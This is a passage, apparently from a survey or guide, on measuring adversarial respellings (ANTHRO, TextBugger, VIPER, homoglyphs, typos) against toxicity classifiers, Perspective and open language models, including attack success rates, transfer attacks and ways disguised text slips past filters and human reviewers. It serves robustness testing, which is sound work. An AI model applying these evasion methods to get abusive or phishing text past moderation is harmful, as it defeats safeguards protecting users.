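Small samples make the distance between invented and observed alterations look larger than it is. Even two random batches of 50 human respellings from the same source would differ somewhat. A tester can split the human data in half, measure the distance between the halves, and treat that as roughly the lowest distance a generator can be expected to reach on a sample of that size.

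The platform also matters. Twitter did not restrict the eating-disorder tags, and Stewart and colleagues found a variant in only 15 per cent of a sample of tweets about the same subjects, compared with 52 per cent of the Instagram posts. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had one that was more than a single edit from the original. A rule that makes one edit per word could in principle reproduce the variants in the other 585. On Instagram, it could produce at most 253 of the 632 variants in the table. The two sites have somewhat different users, but Instagram's restrictions are the most likely reason for most of this difference, since variants became more common there after April 2012 and did not on Twitter. Kaushik and Hasan report a similar case in the Roblox chats, where a user whose respelling had been masked by the filter sent a more distorted one that still sounded like the original.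 A generator that matches writing on an unmoderated site may therefore match writing on a strictly moderated one poorly.

### Human patterns that letter edits miss

A program that makes one random letter edit can't produce some common human changes and is very unlikely to produce others. Le and colleagues point to capitals that highlight a second word, as in "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans". Swapping, deleting or replacing letters can't create the capitals. "RepubLIEcans" also needs an extra "e" after the "i". Inserting one random letter into "republicans" can produce about 300 different strings, and only one has the "e" in that position.

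People also put hyphens between syllables, as in "vac-cine" and "de-pres-sion". A rule that inserts one hyphen at random into "vaccine" can put it in six places, and a rule that inserts two into "depression" can place them in 36 ways. A program can produce the other placements, such as "depr-essi-on", just as easily, but they look less like something a person would write.

Random edits are similarly unlikely to produce respellings based on sound. Only one of the 250 ways to replace a single letter in "republican" gives "republikan". Zéroe has a separate operation for sound-based respelling, so this is a weakness of simple letter edits rather than of all designed rules. Other sound-based changes alter much more than one letter. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* gives the example of "leg booty" for "LGBT", which reads the initials as if they were a word, and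 ANTHRO would miss this too.

Gray, Danforth and Dodds (2019), in *Hahahaha, Duuuude, Yeeessss!*, studied stretched words in about 100 billion tweets posted between 2008 and 2016. The standard spelling of "goal" was about 100 times as common as its most frequent stretched version, and people who stretched the word were more likely to add a few letters than one. They repeated the "o" most, the "a" and "l" about two-thirds as much, and the "g" hardly at all. A rule that doubles one random letter therefore matches neither the typical length nor the typical position of these changes. However, the researchers chose their words by searching for strings with about 30 repeated letters, so the pattern may not hold for words that people stretch only slightly.

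Ye, Le and Lee (2023) report in *NoisyHate* that ANTHRO's output leans towards certain kinds of change, such as repeated letters. To make their test set varied, they gave the rarer kinds a higher chance of selection. Because of this sampling, the human-written spellings in *NoisyHate* don't show how often people make each kind of change.

Le and colleagues are probably right that it is very hard, if not impossible, for a program to generate all human perturbations, but a useful generator doesn't need to. Much of the gap comes from rules that choose positions and amounts at random, and measurements of what people write can correct those rules. They could put hyphens at syllable breaks, look for short words inside longer ones, and draw the number of repeated letters from figures like those for "goal". Jokes such as "leg booty" are harder to anticipate.

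Recent work still relies on simple rules. *ContiGuard* (2026), which trains a detector to keep up with new kinds of evasion, uses 4,000 examples of each kind of change and alters 20 per cent of the words in a text. Its examples of repetition, such as "iddiot", add a single letter. Equal numbers may suit its purpose of presenting the detector with one new kind of change after another, but the results don't show how the detector would perform on the mixture of changes people normally make.

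### Later comparisons

Later researchers have compared real and generated alterations by testing how well programs can restore the original text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud for *BitAbuse*. They found 26,591 sentences in which scammers had replaced letters, mostly vowels, with look-alikes. They also used VIPER to alter about 299,000 unaltered sentences from the same source, and tried five restoration methods on each set.

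All five methods restored the scammers' text more accurately than VIPER's. The best method, a language model that reads character by character, restored 99.8 per cent of words in the real sentences and 95.3 per cent in VIPER's. When the researchers trained it on only 1 per cent of each set, it restored 97.0 per cent of words in the real sentences but only 53.2 per cent in VIPER's, even though it had about eleven times as many VIPER sentences to train on. This supports the finding that VIPER's output differs from human writing. It also shows that human alterations can be much more regular than random ones, so a test with VIPER would make this kind of phishing look harder to handle than it is. However, scammers reuse templates, so near-copies of the same sentence may have helped the model with the real text.

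The homoglyph study by Cooper and colleagues suggests the opposite. They inserted their 2,433 human-written forms into ordinary tweets, replacing every word for which they had a form and choosing at random when there were several. Every altered spelling in the generated tweets was therefore one that a person had used. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, restore both these tweets and 700 real ones. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with the standard spelling, the restored text averaged 0.96 for the generated tweets and 0.89 for the real ones. Before restoration, the scores were 0.64 and 0.53, so the real tweets were also further from standard spelling to begin with. The two sets contain different tweets, which could explain part of the difference, but using attested spellings evidently wasn't enough to make the generated tweets as hard to restore as the real ones.

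Typing errors raise the same problem of frequency. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) draws on more than 40,000 real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, but inserts them at a fixed ratio of 0.2. Few published articles have errors in close to a fifth of their words. The collection also has few misspelled names, which are fairly rare in Wikipedia articles, so it would be a weak test of a classifier that has to recognise people or companies.

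## Asking readers whether the altered text passes

A corpus count shows that people have used a spelling, but not that it fits the sentence a generator puts it in. If a program uses "dirt", one of ANTHRO's false matches, to turn "They took the dirty road" into "They took the dirt road", every word is one people use, but the meaning has changed. Other spellings found in a corpus make sense only to the group that uses them, or look normal on a forum but strange in a business email. Testers need readers to catch these cases, and readers' answers depend a good deal on what they are asked.

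### Three different questions

Researchers have asked readers whether an altered text keeps its meaning, whether it looks like something a person wrote, and whether they notice any change at all. One text can pass on one question and fail on another. The answers below are guesses at what most readers would say:

| Altered text | Meaning kept? | Looks human-written? | Change noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
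| That was a stoopid idea | yes | yes | yes |
| That was a stuzpid idea | probably | doubtful | yes |
| The floor was dirtу (the last letter is Cyrillic) | yes | yes | no |
| They took the dirt road (from "dirty road") | no | yes | no |

The wording of the question about meaning also matters. Morris and colleagues object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. "Dirty road" and "dirt road" differ by one letter, so the problem is at least as bad for spelling changes. Morris and colleagues would ask readers whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. Two attacks that replace whole words scored 3.28 and 2.70.

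Morris and colleagues hold that a misspelling preserves the meaning as long as readers can correct the word. A tester can check this directly by showing people only the altered text and asking them to type it in standard spelling, much as Eger and colleagues did for VIPER.

### ANTHRO against TextBugger

Le and colleagues asked readers to compare ANTHRO's output with TextBugger's. They ran both attacks against BERT on 200 comments and kept the comments whose label both attacks flipped. Readers saw the original comment with the two altered versions and chose the one that better preserved its meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version that a person was more likely to have written. Readers could also say they couldn't decide. One version of "He is a CHEATER, and the article should say that" had "CHETAER" and the other had "CHETER".

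One group of readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They had to live in North America and have completed at least 5,000 tasks, with 98 per cent approved. The other group were professional annotators with long experience of labelling toxic text.

| Readers | Question | Chose ANTHRO | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Keeps the meaning better | 40 of 49 | 82% | 69–90% |
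| Crowd workers | More likely human-written | 34 of 48 | 71% | 57–82% |
| Professionals | Keeps the meaning better | 33 of 44 | 75% | 61–85% |
| Professionals | More likely human-written | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |

The paper gives the shares and the test statistics, and the counts in the table are the whole numbers that reproduce both. The totals vary from row to row, probably because the researchers left out people who couldn't decide. If they left out many, the shares overstate readers' overall preference for ANTHRO.

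All four results are statistically significant. If readers had no preference, a result this far in ANTHRO's favour would occur less than once in 500 tries. But the intervals are wide, and they would be wider if several judgements came from the same person or were about the same comment.

The paper's abstract describes these results as increases of 50 per cent in preserving meaning and 40 per cent in "stealthiness", meaning how human-written the text looks. Both figures are measured from the 50 per cent share that ANTHRO would get if readers had no preference:

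$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{share choosing ANTHRO} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

ANTHRO's two shares for meaning average 0.785, which is 57 per cent above an even split, and its two for human-likeness average 0.705, which is 41 per cent above. Readers who made a choice picked ANTHRO's version between three and four times as often as TextBugger's for meaning, and more than twice as often for human-likeness. These shares measure which version readers preferred, so the 57 per cent gain does not mean that 57 per cent more texts kept their meaning.

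A preference also doesn't show that either version would pass on its own. Readers can prefer "CHETER" to "CHETAER" even if they find both odd. They never had to compare an altered comment with an ordinary one. They also saw the original in both tasks, so they didn't have to work out the altered word as someone reading the comment online would.

The choice of comments and target classifier limits the study too. Comments that both attacks can flip may need fewer changes than the rest, which would make both attacks look better than they usually do. The study also provides little evidence about respellings such as "democRATs", because this version of BERT ignored capital letters.

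### Why readers preferred the human spellings

Le and colleagues also collected the readers' reasons for judging ANTHRO's spellings more human. Some of their examples are:

| Reason | ANTHRO | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a real typing error | stuupid | sutpid |
| Easier to understand | faiilure | faioure |
| Keeps the meaning | dummb | dub |
| Gets more search results | kiills | klils |
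| Familiar from other websites | ign0rant | ignorajt |

The first reason fits the typing data from phone users, in which extra letters were about twelve times as common as swapped ones. The fourth is a problem for the study because some annotators searched Reddit to see how often people used a spelling, which partly repeats the corpus count that the reader study was supposed to supplement. ANTHRO had an advantage with these annotators because some of its spellings came from Reddit.

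Readers also found it more natural to disguise an insult than to turn "edited" into "ewited", so some of ANTHRO's lead may come from which words it altered rather than how it spelled them. A study that altered the same word in both versions would separate the two effects.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a combined attack that could use spellings from either source. It beat TextBugger on human-likeness about as often as ANTHRO alone had (70 and 73 per cent). It won less often on meaning, with 64 per cent among crowd workers and 68 per cent among professionals. Le and colleagues suggest that a few familiar spellings are enough to make a whole comment look human, while a single bad one can spoil its meaning. That is plausible, but each test had fewer than 50 judgements, so the drop for meaning could be due to chance.

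### Checking the sentences in *NoisyHate*

For *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues asked workers to judge sentences containing human-written perturbations, and discarded those that failed. Each sentence had one important word altered in one of five ways, including mixed capitals, abbreviations and special characters. The set shrank from 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then to 1,339, or 63 per cent of the original. Ye and colleagues published the final version in June 2025, with basic tests of classifiers and of programs that restore standard spelling.

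Every altered spelling came from human writing, but more than a third of the sentences failed the workers' check. This is the clearest evidence that taking spellings from human writing isn't enough to make a test sentence usable. Some of the discarded spellings may have been hard to read, and others may have been different words that ANTHRO's search returned by mistake. Workers may also have rejected slang that they didn't know but that the intended readers would have understood. Rejecting such slang makes the test less realistic, because people often use shared codes to keep outsiders from understanding.

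Sentences with mixed capitals were kept most often, at 88.8 per cent. Abbreviations and special characters each had more than 30 per cent of their sentences dropped. Unlike a word with odd capitals, an abbreviation requires the reader to supply missing letters.

These losses also changed the mix of alterations. If Ye and colleagues had started with equal numbers of abbreviations and mixed capitals, they would have ended with at least 27 per cent more mixed capitals. They had also deliberately oversampled the rarer kinds, so *NoisyHate* contains real people's spellings, but not in the proportions in which people use them.

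A tester can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately for each kind of alteration and weighting it by how common that kind is in real messages:

$$R = \sum_t q_t\,e_t$$

Here *e*ₜ is the classifier's error rate on alterations of kind *t*, and *q*ₜ is that kind's share of real alterations. Suppose a classifier errs on 5 per cent of words with mixed capitals and 40 per cent of words with special characters. Its overall error rate is 22.5 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, but 8.5 per cent if people use mixed capitals nine times as often. The shares have to come from a sample of messages like those the classifier will handle, and *NoisyHate* doesn't provide such a sample.

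### What studies of replaced words can add

The largest of these reader studies tested attacks that replace whole words. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each of their 378 participants five altered and five unaltered reviews, in random order, from films and services. The altered reviews came from nine attacks. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it:

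| Result | Altered reviews | Unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered it | 60.33% | 21.43% |

The unaltered reviews provide the baseline that the ANTHRO study lacks. Participants mislabelled 28 per cent of the altered reviews but also 11 per cent of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the apparent changes in meaning. Similarly, people who knew that some reviews had been through a program found more than one in five of the unaltered ones suspicious.

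When participants thought a review had been altered, they found 45 per cent of the altered words. In a separate task where they were told how many to look for, they found 52 per cent. They suspected 86.8 per cent of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", compared with 25.5 per cent of those they rated "very clear".

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but their figures may show the opposite. Participants thought a computer had altered 73.0 per cent of the texts in the "no" column of the grammar results and 44.6 per cent of those in the "yes" column. The question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" probably means that it contained errors. If so, readers were more suspicious of texts with errors, and they might react to misspellings in the same way.

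The researchers left out character-level attacks because they considered them easy to detect and reversible with a spelling checker, but they didn't test this with readers. In Tonni and colleagues' earlier study of film reviews, misspelled reviews looked only slightly more suspicious than unaltered ones. People are used to seeing typing errors, but they rarely see a word replaced with a synonym that doesn't fit the context, such as "porcelain" for the country China.

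That last example comes from *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025). Readers saw original reviews beside altered versions, with the changed words marked, and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). One word-replacing attack averaged 2.82 on customer reviews and 2.94 on film reviews. Readers rated only 9.8 per cent of the customer review pairs and 17.1 per cent of the film review pairs "very close". Versions with altered names were rated less close than average, at 3.12.

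The readers often disagreed. Three people rated 300 pairs of customer reviews, and all three gave the same score to only 7 per cent of the pairs. This matters for the second part of the study, in which Tonni and colleagues added rules against changing names, using the wrong grammatical form or inserting foreign words. They applied the rules to 449 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and the new versions scored better in 247 cases. They used the new version only in those cases, which reduced the average score for the customer reviews from 2.82 to 2.54.

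Some of that improvement is probably chance. When ratings vary this much, pairs with very bad scores will tend to score better the second time even if nobody changes them. Rating the old versions again would have shown how much of the improvement came from the new rules. The same problem can affect anyone who discards spellings based on one reader's opinion.

The percentages from these two studies don't apply to spelling changes, because replacing a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a misspelled word is usually still recognisable. The link between unclear text and suspicion is more likely to apply, since there is no obvious reason for it to depend on how the text became unclear. Tests of any kind of change need unaltered texts and several readers per text.

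### Removing invalid examples

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, worked with a mixture of character and word changes. The researchers, from Amazon, used 25 attack recipes to produce 936,742 texts that were supposed to be toxic but look harmless to a classifier. They removed duplicates, ran a grammar checker, and used language models to filter out texts that seemed unnatural or were no longer toxic. This left 264,672 texts. Human annotators rated a sample of 200 at each stage:

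| Stage | Texts left | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated texts | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar checked | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Texts judged non-toxic removed | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The annotators judged about one in nine of the generated texts not toxic. A classifier that called such a text harmless would be right, but the attack would still count as a success. In one of the paper's examples, an attack changed "incompetent" to "capable". Character changes are less likely to fail this way, though they can, as "dub" for "dumb" shows. Zhu and colleagues don't report word changes and character changes separately, so a tester can't apply the one-in-nine figure to spelling changes.

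The filtering may also have removed many useful examples. The last step discarded 137,110 texts. Judging by the toxic shares before and after it, about 104,000 of those, or three-quarters, were toxic. This estimate is rough because it relies on samples of 200, but a large number is likely. The filter kept a text only if two language models classified it as toxic, so it tended to discard disguised texts that the models missed, which a tester would want to keep when looking for a classifier's weaknesses.

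The gain in naturalness, from 79.63 to 85.99 per cent, could be chance with samples of this size. The annotators' instructions were also unclear about deliberate respelling. The instructions defined natural text as something a person could plausibly write, including internet language. But one of the guiding questions was whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, and the instructions didn't specify whether a "yes" made the text more or less natural. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether "stup1d" is natural when a person writes it to get past a filter.

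### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls it "necessary" that people cannot easily notice an attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) similarly argues that attacks that produce invalid words would struggle against a real system, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot those words. The survey accepts such attacks only as a way to make classifiers more robust.

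This requirement comes from research on images, where a program can change pixels too slightly for anyone to see. If the picture looks the same, its correct label must be the same too. Morris and colleagues point out that text has no real equivalent, because two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. Homoglyphs are nearly an exception on screen, since a reader can't see that the last letter of "dirtу" is Cyrillic. Most other spelling changes are visible, so a tester has to check separately that the meaning survives. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore distinguishes attacks that try to keep the text looking the same from those that try to keep its meaning the same.

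The survey's practical argument is weaker. The Roblox users got visible changes past a real filter, and the people Chen and colleagues describe sending insults only need their readers to understand the message. Requiring invisible changes would exclude "stup1d" and many other respellings people use. A spelling checker might still stop these respellings, but that depends on the defence, not on whether a reader notices the change.

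An attacker whose text has to get past a person needs more, and what they need depends on the kind of text. A moderator who reads "stup1d" as an insult can remove it however natural the spelling looks, although natural spelling may still help someone posting thousands of comments avoid being identified as a machine. The wording of a fake review or a phishing email can seem innocent, so a human reviewer may have no reason to remove it if the spelling raises no suspicion. Morris and colleagues add that suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework could look odd in an academic paper.

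Human reviewers are also a poor filter when altered texts are rare. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, half the reviews in the first part were altered, and about 74 per cent of those that participants called altered really were. If only one text in 100 were altered and participants judged texts in the same way, that share would fall to 3 per cent. People who haven't been told to look for altered text would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would also miss more altered texts. An attacker may therefore get past human review with text that looks no stranger than the many odd but genuine messages around it.

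## Running the attack and reading the success rate

After readers have checked a sample of the altered texts, a tester can run the attack and measure its success rate. This rate depends on the classifier, but also on which spellings the attack may use, how it chooses among them and how many queries it may make.

A success rate also ignores the texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Suppose classifier A catches 95 per cent of toxic comments and an attack flips 20 per cent of those, while classifier B catches 70 per cent and the attack flips 10 per cent. The attack succeeds less often against B, but afterwards B catches only 63 per cent of toxic comments, while A catches 76 per cent. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack as well is safer.

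### ANTHRO and TextBugger on the same texts

Le and colleagues tested their attacks on three collections of labelled texts: toxic comments (160,000), hate speech (25,000) and cyberbullying (449,000). They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 80 per cent of each collection, used another 10 per cent to pick the best version of each model, and kept the last 10 per cent for testing. Before any attack, the models had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.97. The researchers then attacked 200 test texts from each collection, and ran the whole experiment three times with different random draws.

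The attacks only tried to make abusive texts look harmless, which is what someone evading a filter wants. ANTHRO borrows TextBugger's way of scoring words and uses the same kind of greedy search, so the comparison is mostly about which spellings each attack can try. These are the success rates without any normaliser, in per cent:

| Attack | Target | Toxic comments | Hate speech | Cyberbullying | Mean |
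|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | BERT | 76 | 94 | 78 | 83 |
| ANTHRO | BERT | 72 | 82 | 71 | 75 |
| TextBugger | RoBERTa | 77 | 87 | 72 | 79 |
| ANTHRO | RoBERTa | 84 | 93 | 78 | 85 |

If the three draws hardly overlapped, each figure for a single collection comes from at most 600 texts and has a margin of error of around 3 points. For BERT, the four-point gap between the attacks on toxic comments could therefore be chance. The 12-point gap on hate speech is almost certainly too large to be chance, and it accounts for more than half of TextBugger's lead on BERT.

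Le and colleagues attribute the reversal on RoBERTa to capital letters, which this version of BERT ignores. Of the attacks they tested, only ANTHRO changes capitals. This fits ANTHRO's average, which is 10 points higher on RoBERTa than on BERT. But TextBugger, which doesn't change capitals, averages 4 points lower on RoBERTa, so something else must also differ between the models, perhaps how they split words. Lowercasing all text before it reached RoBERTa would have shown how much of ANTHRO's gain comes from capitals, but Le and colleagues don't report such a test.

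Some of ANTHRO's successes on RoBERTa may come only from capitalizing a word, because its search can return "STUPID" for "stupid". If that change flips the label, RoBERTa has a real weakness, but a tester could have found it without collecting any respellings. It would help to know in what share of the successful texts only the capitalization changed.

These results don't support the idea that realistic spelling alone makes an attack stronger. The news comments contained 56 per cent of ANTHRO's spellings and only 7 per cent of TextBugger's, yet TextBugger succeeded more often against BERT. VIPER changed RoBERTa's prediction on nearly every text, using spellings that almost nobody writes. Le and colleagues claim only that ANTHRO offers the best trade-off between success, keeping the meaning and looking human-written.

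Realism can even be expected to weaken a worst-case attack. Let *B* be all the altered versions of a text that an attack may try, and let *A* be the part of *B* that uses only attested spellings. Then

$$\max_{x'\in A}\mathbf{1}(f(x')\neq y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B}\mathbf{1}(f(x')\neq y)$$

because any version in *A* that fools the classifier is also in *B*. (A greedy search doesn't try everything, so it can occasionally do better with fewer choices.) Human-written forms can still strengthen an attack if they include spellings that the rules can't produce, and Le and colleagues tested this by combining the two sources.

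### Where the 83 and 91 per cent come from

The abstract of *Perturbations in the Wild* gives success rates of about 83 per cent on BERT and 91 per cent on RoBERTa. Both figures belong to the combined attack, ANTHRO-beta, which can use TextBugger's spellings as well as the human-written ones. They also come from the test with all three normalisers switched on. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from that test, and the last two give the share of readers' choices that went to each attack over TextBugger:

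| Attack | Success on BERT | Success on RoBERTa | Keeps the meaning better | More likely human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69% | 64% | – | – |
| ANTHRO | 63% | 84% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| ANTHRO-beta | 83% | 91% | 66% | 71.5% |

The abstract combines ANTHRO-beta's success rates with ANTHRO's result for preserving meaning, but neither attack achieved both. A tester has to choose between them. ANTHRO-beta's success rate on BERT is 20 points higher than ANTHRO's, but readers preferred it to TextBugger for preserving meaning less often than they preferred ANTHRO.

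Without normalisers, ANTHRO-beta had a success rate of 89 per cent on BERT and 92 per cent on RoBERTa, 6 and 7 points above the better of its two sources. Adding any spellings would probably have raised the rate, because the search can then pick the most damaging form of each word from a longer list. A fairer test of the human-written forms would give TextBugger the same number of extra rule-made spellings and compare the gains. It would also help to know how many of the spellings in the successful texts came from each source.

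The gain is also smaller than it would be if the two attacks failed independently. On BERT, ANTHRO fails on 25 per cent of texts and TextBugger on 17 per cent. If those failures were independent, both attacks would fail on only about 4 per cent of texts, and running them separately would flip the other 96 per cent. ANTHRO-beta flips 89 per cent, which suggests that the two attacks mostly fail on the same texts.

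Both attacks work without abusive language. Against Google's commercial service for rating sentiment, ANTHRO succeeded 80 per cent of the time and ANTHRO-beta 86 per cent. Against Google's service for sorting texts by topic, the figures were 93 and 100 per cent.

### Perspective under random and searched alterations

The precision figures that Le and colleagues report for Perspective convert into success rates like those above, if every test used the same 200 toxic comments and no alteration made Perspective flag a comment it had missed before:

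| Spelling | Share flagged | Comments flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 | 190 | – |
| 25% of each comment altered at random | 0.90 | 180 | 5% |
| 50% of each comment altered at random | 0.82 | 164 | 14% |
| ANTHRO-beta's search | 0.12 | 24 | 87% |

Random alteration does little damage partly because it often misses the insult. Suppose that one word in each comment makes it toxic, and that Perspective flags a share *s* of comments when that word is altered. If a test alters a share *r* of the words, the share flagged overall should be

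$$0.95\,(1-r) + s\,r$$

The observed 0.90 at *r* = 0.25 gives *s* = 0.75, and the observed 0.82 at *r* = 0.5 gives *s* = 0.69. These estimates are close, which suggests that the simple model is roughly right. If so, replacing the key word with a randomly chosen human-written spelling would flip between 21 and 27 per cent of the comments that Perspective normally flags. That is well above the 5 and 14 per cent in the table, although many comments contain more than one insult.

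Some of these random alterations probably changed very little, because ANTHRO's search can return the standard spelling or one that differs only in capitals.

Unlike the random tests, the search targets the most important words, picks the most damaging spelling of each, and can use TextBugger's forms as well as human-written ones. Le and colleagues don't separate these effects. A tester could do so by first altering only the most important word with a random human-written spelling, then searching among the human-written spellings, and finally adding TextBugger's forms. The estimate above suggests that the first step would account for about a quarter of the flipped labels or a little more, and that the rest would come from the later steps or from altering several important words at once.

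Le and colleagues attacked Perspective both directly and through a BERT classifier of their own. In the second method, known as a transfer attack, the attacker searches for spellings that fool their own model, then sends the finished text to the target. This method needs no feedback from the target, so a limit on queries wouldn't stop it. It isn't clear from the paper's text which method produced the 0.12.

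The later *CRYPTEXT* paper by Le and colleagues reports that randomly altering 25 per cent of the text lowered Perspective's accuracy by nearly 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent at the same alteration rate in the group's earlier test. *CRYPTEXT* allows up to three edits by default, while ANTHRO's attack allows one, so the later test may have used more distorted spellings or more words that ANTHRO's search had matched by mistake.

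### One altered word per sentence

In *NoisyHate*, each sentence has one important word altered, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of respelling the word that matters. Counting any score above 0.5 as toxic, Ye and colleagues found that Perspective labelled 81.4 per cent of the sentences correctly in standard spelling and 67.2 per cent after the alteration. A BERT classifier labelled 55.7 per cent of the altered sentences correctly.

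Perspective's drop of 14.2 points corresponds to a net success rate of 17 per cent (14.2 divided by 81.4). This is a little below the 21 to 27 per cent estimated from the random tests, perhaps because *NoisyHate* leaves out spellings that readers rejected and oversamples the rarer kinds of change. Both results suggest that Perspective still recognised most comments with one key word respelled in a way people use.

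An attacker who can try again will do better. If each new spelling of the key word has a probability *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *q* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^q$$

If each attempt has an independent probability *p* = 0.17 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43 per cent after three attempts and 84 per cent after ten. The real figures would be lower, because some comments are easy to disguise and others would be flagged whatever the spelling. Even so, a success rate means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

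All the sentences in this test are toxic, so the accuracy figures don't measure false alarms. A classifier that called every text toxic would score 100 per cent. A website operator could also raise Perspective's accuracy on this test by lowering the threshold for toxicity from 0.5 to 0.3, but would then remove more harmless comments too. Because the test has no harmless sentences, BERT's 55.7 per cent can't be compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

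False alarms can easily outnumber the extra toxic posts caught. Suppose 10,000 posts contain a respelled word and 400 of them are toxic. A change to the classifier that recovered the 14.2 percentage points Perspective lost would catch about 57 more toxic posts. If the change also made the classifier wrongly flag 2 per cent of the other 9,600 posts, it would produce 192 false alarms. To measure false alarms, a tester needs harmless sentences with the same kinds of respelling, such as "The floor was diiirty".

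Researchers can add that test for Perspective itself only until 31 December 2026, after which the service will close, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its operators also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, so results from different years may describe different versions. The published figures will still be useful for comparing kinds of test after the service closes.

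### Typing errors in twelve languages

Accidental errors need an average-case test, since nobody chooses them to fool a classifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* provides one using MulTypo, a typo generator that covers twelve languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

The tester sets a typo rate, and at 10 per cent MulTypo makes about one error for every ten words. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, because errors are more common in longer words. In "That was a stupid idea", about 30 per cent of first errors would fall in "stupid". The program never starts an error at the first letter and is more likely to place one later in the word. Each error is a wrong, missing or swapped letter (28.25 per cent each) or an extra letter (15.25 per cent).

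Wrong letters come from the keys directly left or right of the correct one. Swaps involve only letters that a trained typist would type with different hands, because these errors tend to happen when the hands get out of sync. This rule excludes "stuipd", since the right hand types both p and i. It allows "sutpid", though readers in the ANTHRO study found that less like a real typing error than "stuupid".

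MulTypo imitates people typing on a physical keyboard. It swaps letters as often as it types a wrong one, while the phone users in the *Typoist* data left about 22 wrong letters for every swap. Its errors are therefore a poor match for those in comments typed on phones.

To check whether the errors looked natural, the researchers showed 30 sentences to at least 15 people in each language. MulTypo had altered half the sentences, and a naive generator that did not account for keyboard layout had altered the other half. In English, people called 67 per cent of MulTypo's sentences natural and 32 per cent of the naive ones. Averaged over the twelve languages, the figures were 59 and 41 per cent. The difference was statistically significant in every language except Arabic, where people called slightly more of the naive sentences natural.

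The instructions probably raised MulTypo's ratings, because they defined natural errors as ones people might make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent-key errors as an example, which is close to MulTypo's own rule. The two generators also altered different sentences, and participants saw no sentences with real human errors. Nine of the 15 participants who rated Georgian sentences were not fluent in the language. The ratings show that people can tell keyboard-based errors from random ones, but not that they would mistake MulTypo's errors for real ones.

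The researchers then tested 18 open language models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, average scores fell by 3.7 to 9.9 per cent of their original value. The largest Gemma model lost 3.7 per cent and the smallest 9.9, but the largest and smallest Qwen models each lost 5.7. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text, but neither this training nor more examples in the prompt made them more resistant to typos.

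The drop in scores also depended on the task and the language. Qwen's scores on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, hardly changed at a 10 per cent typo rate. On school mathematics problems, its score fell from about 40 to 27 at a rate of 70 per cent. English was among the languages with the smallest drops. At the 10 per cent rate, Gemma's Russian scores fell by 11.9 per cent and Qwen's Bengali scores fell by 17.5 per cent.

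Models generally performed better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was statistically significant at every typo rate for reading comprehension and mathematics, only at the highest rate for translation, and at no rate for XNLI or exam questions. XNLI is the task most like moderation because the model picks one of three labels. These results therefore give little reason to expect a classifier test to come out very differently with MulTypo than with random errors.

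The researchers suggest that models cope better with MulTypo's errors because they saw similar ones in training. They also inserted real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, which allows a check on this explanation. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's scores at a typo rate of 40 per cent, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi where available:

| Task | Naive errors | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo errors |
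|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (XNLI) | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.20 | 63.62 | 64.90 |
| Exam questions | 33.20 | 33.90 | 37.52 |
| School mathematics | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| Translation | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |

The model scored lower with the Wikipedia errors than with MulTypo's in four of these five tasks, and in 13 of the 15 comparisons across all three typo rates. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this, since it should make the Wikipedia errors at least as easy as MulTypo's. MulTypo's effect lies between those of the other two in only two of the 15 comparisons, although the researchers write that it generally does. The Wikipedia data also includes some whole words replaced by words with a different meaning, which would make those texts harder for reasons unrelated to typing.

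Altered numbers may explain part of the large difference in mathematics. MulTypo leaves digits and number words unchanged so that a typo can't change the problem. The paper doesn't say whether the naive generator and the Wikipedia errors also leave them unchanged. If they don't, some altered problems have a different correct answer, and model answers marked wrong may be correct for the problem the model received.

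### What tests of current models leave out

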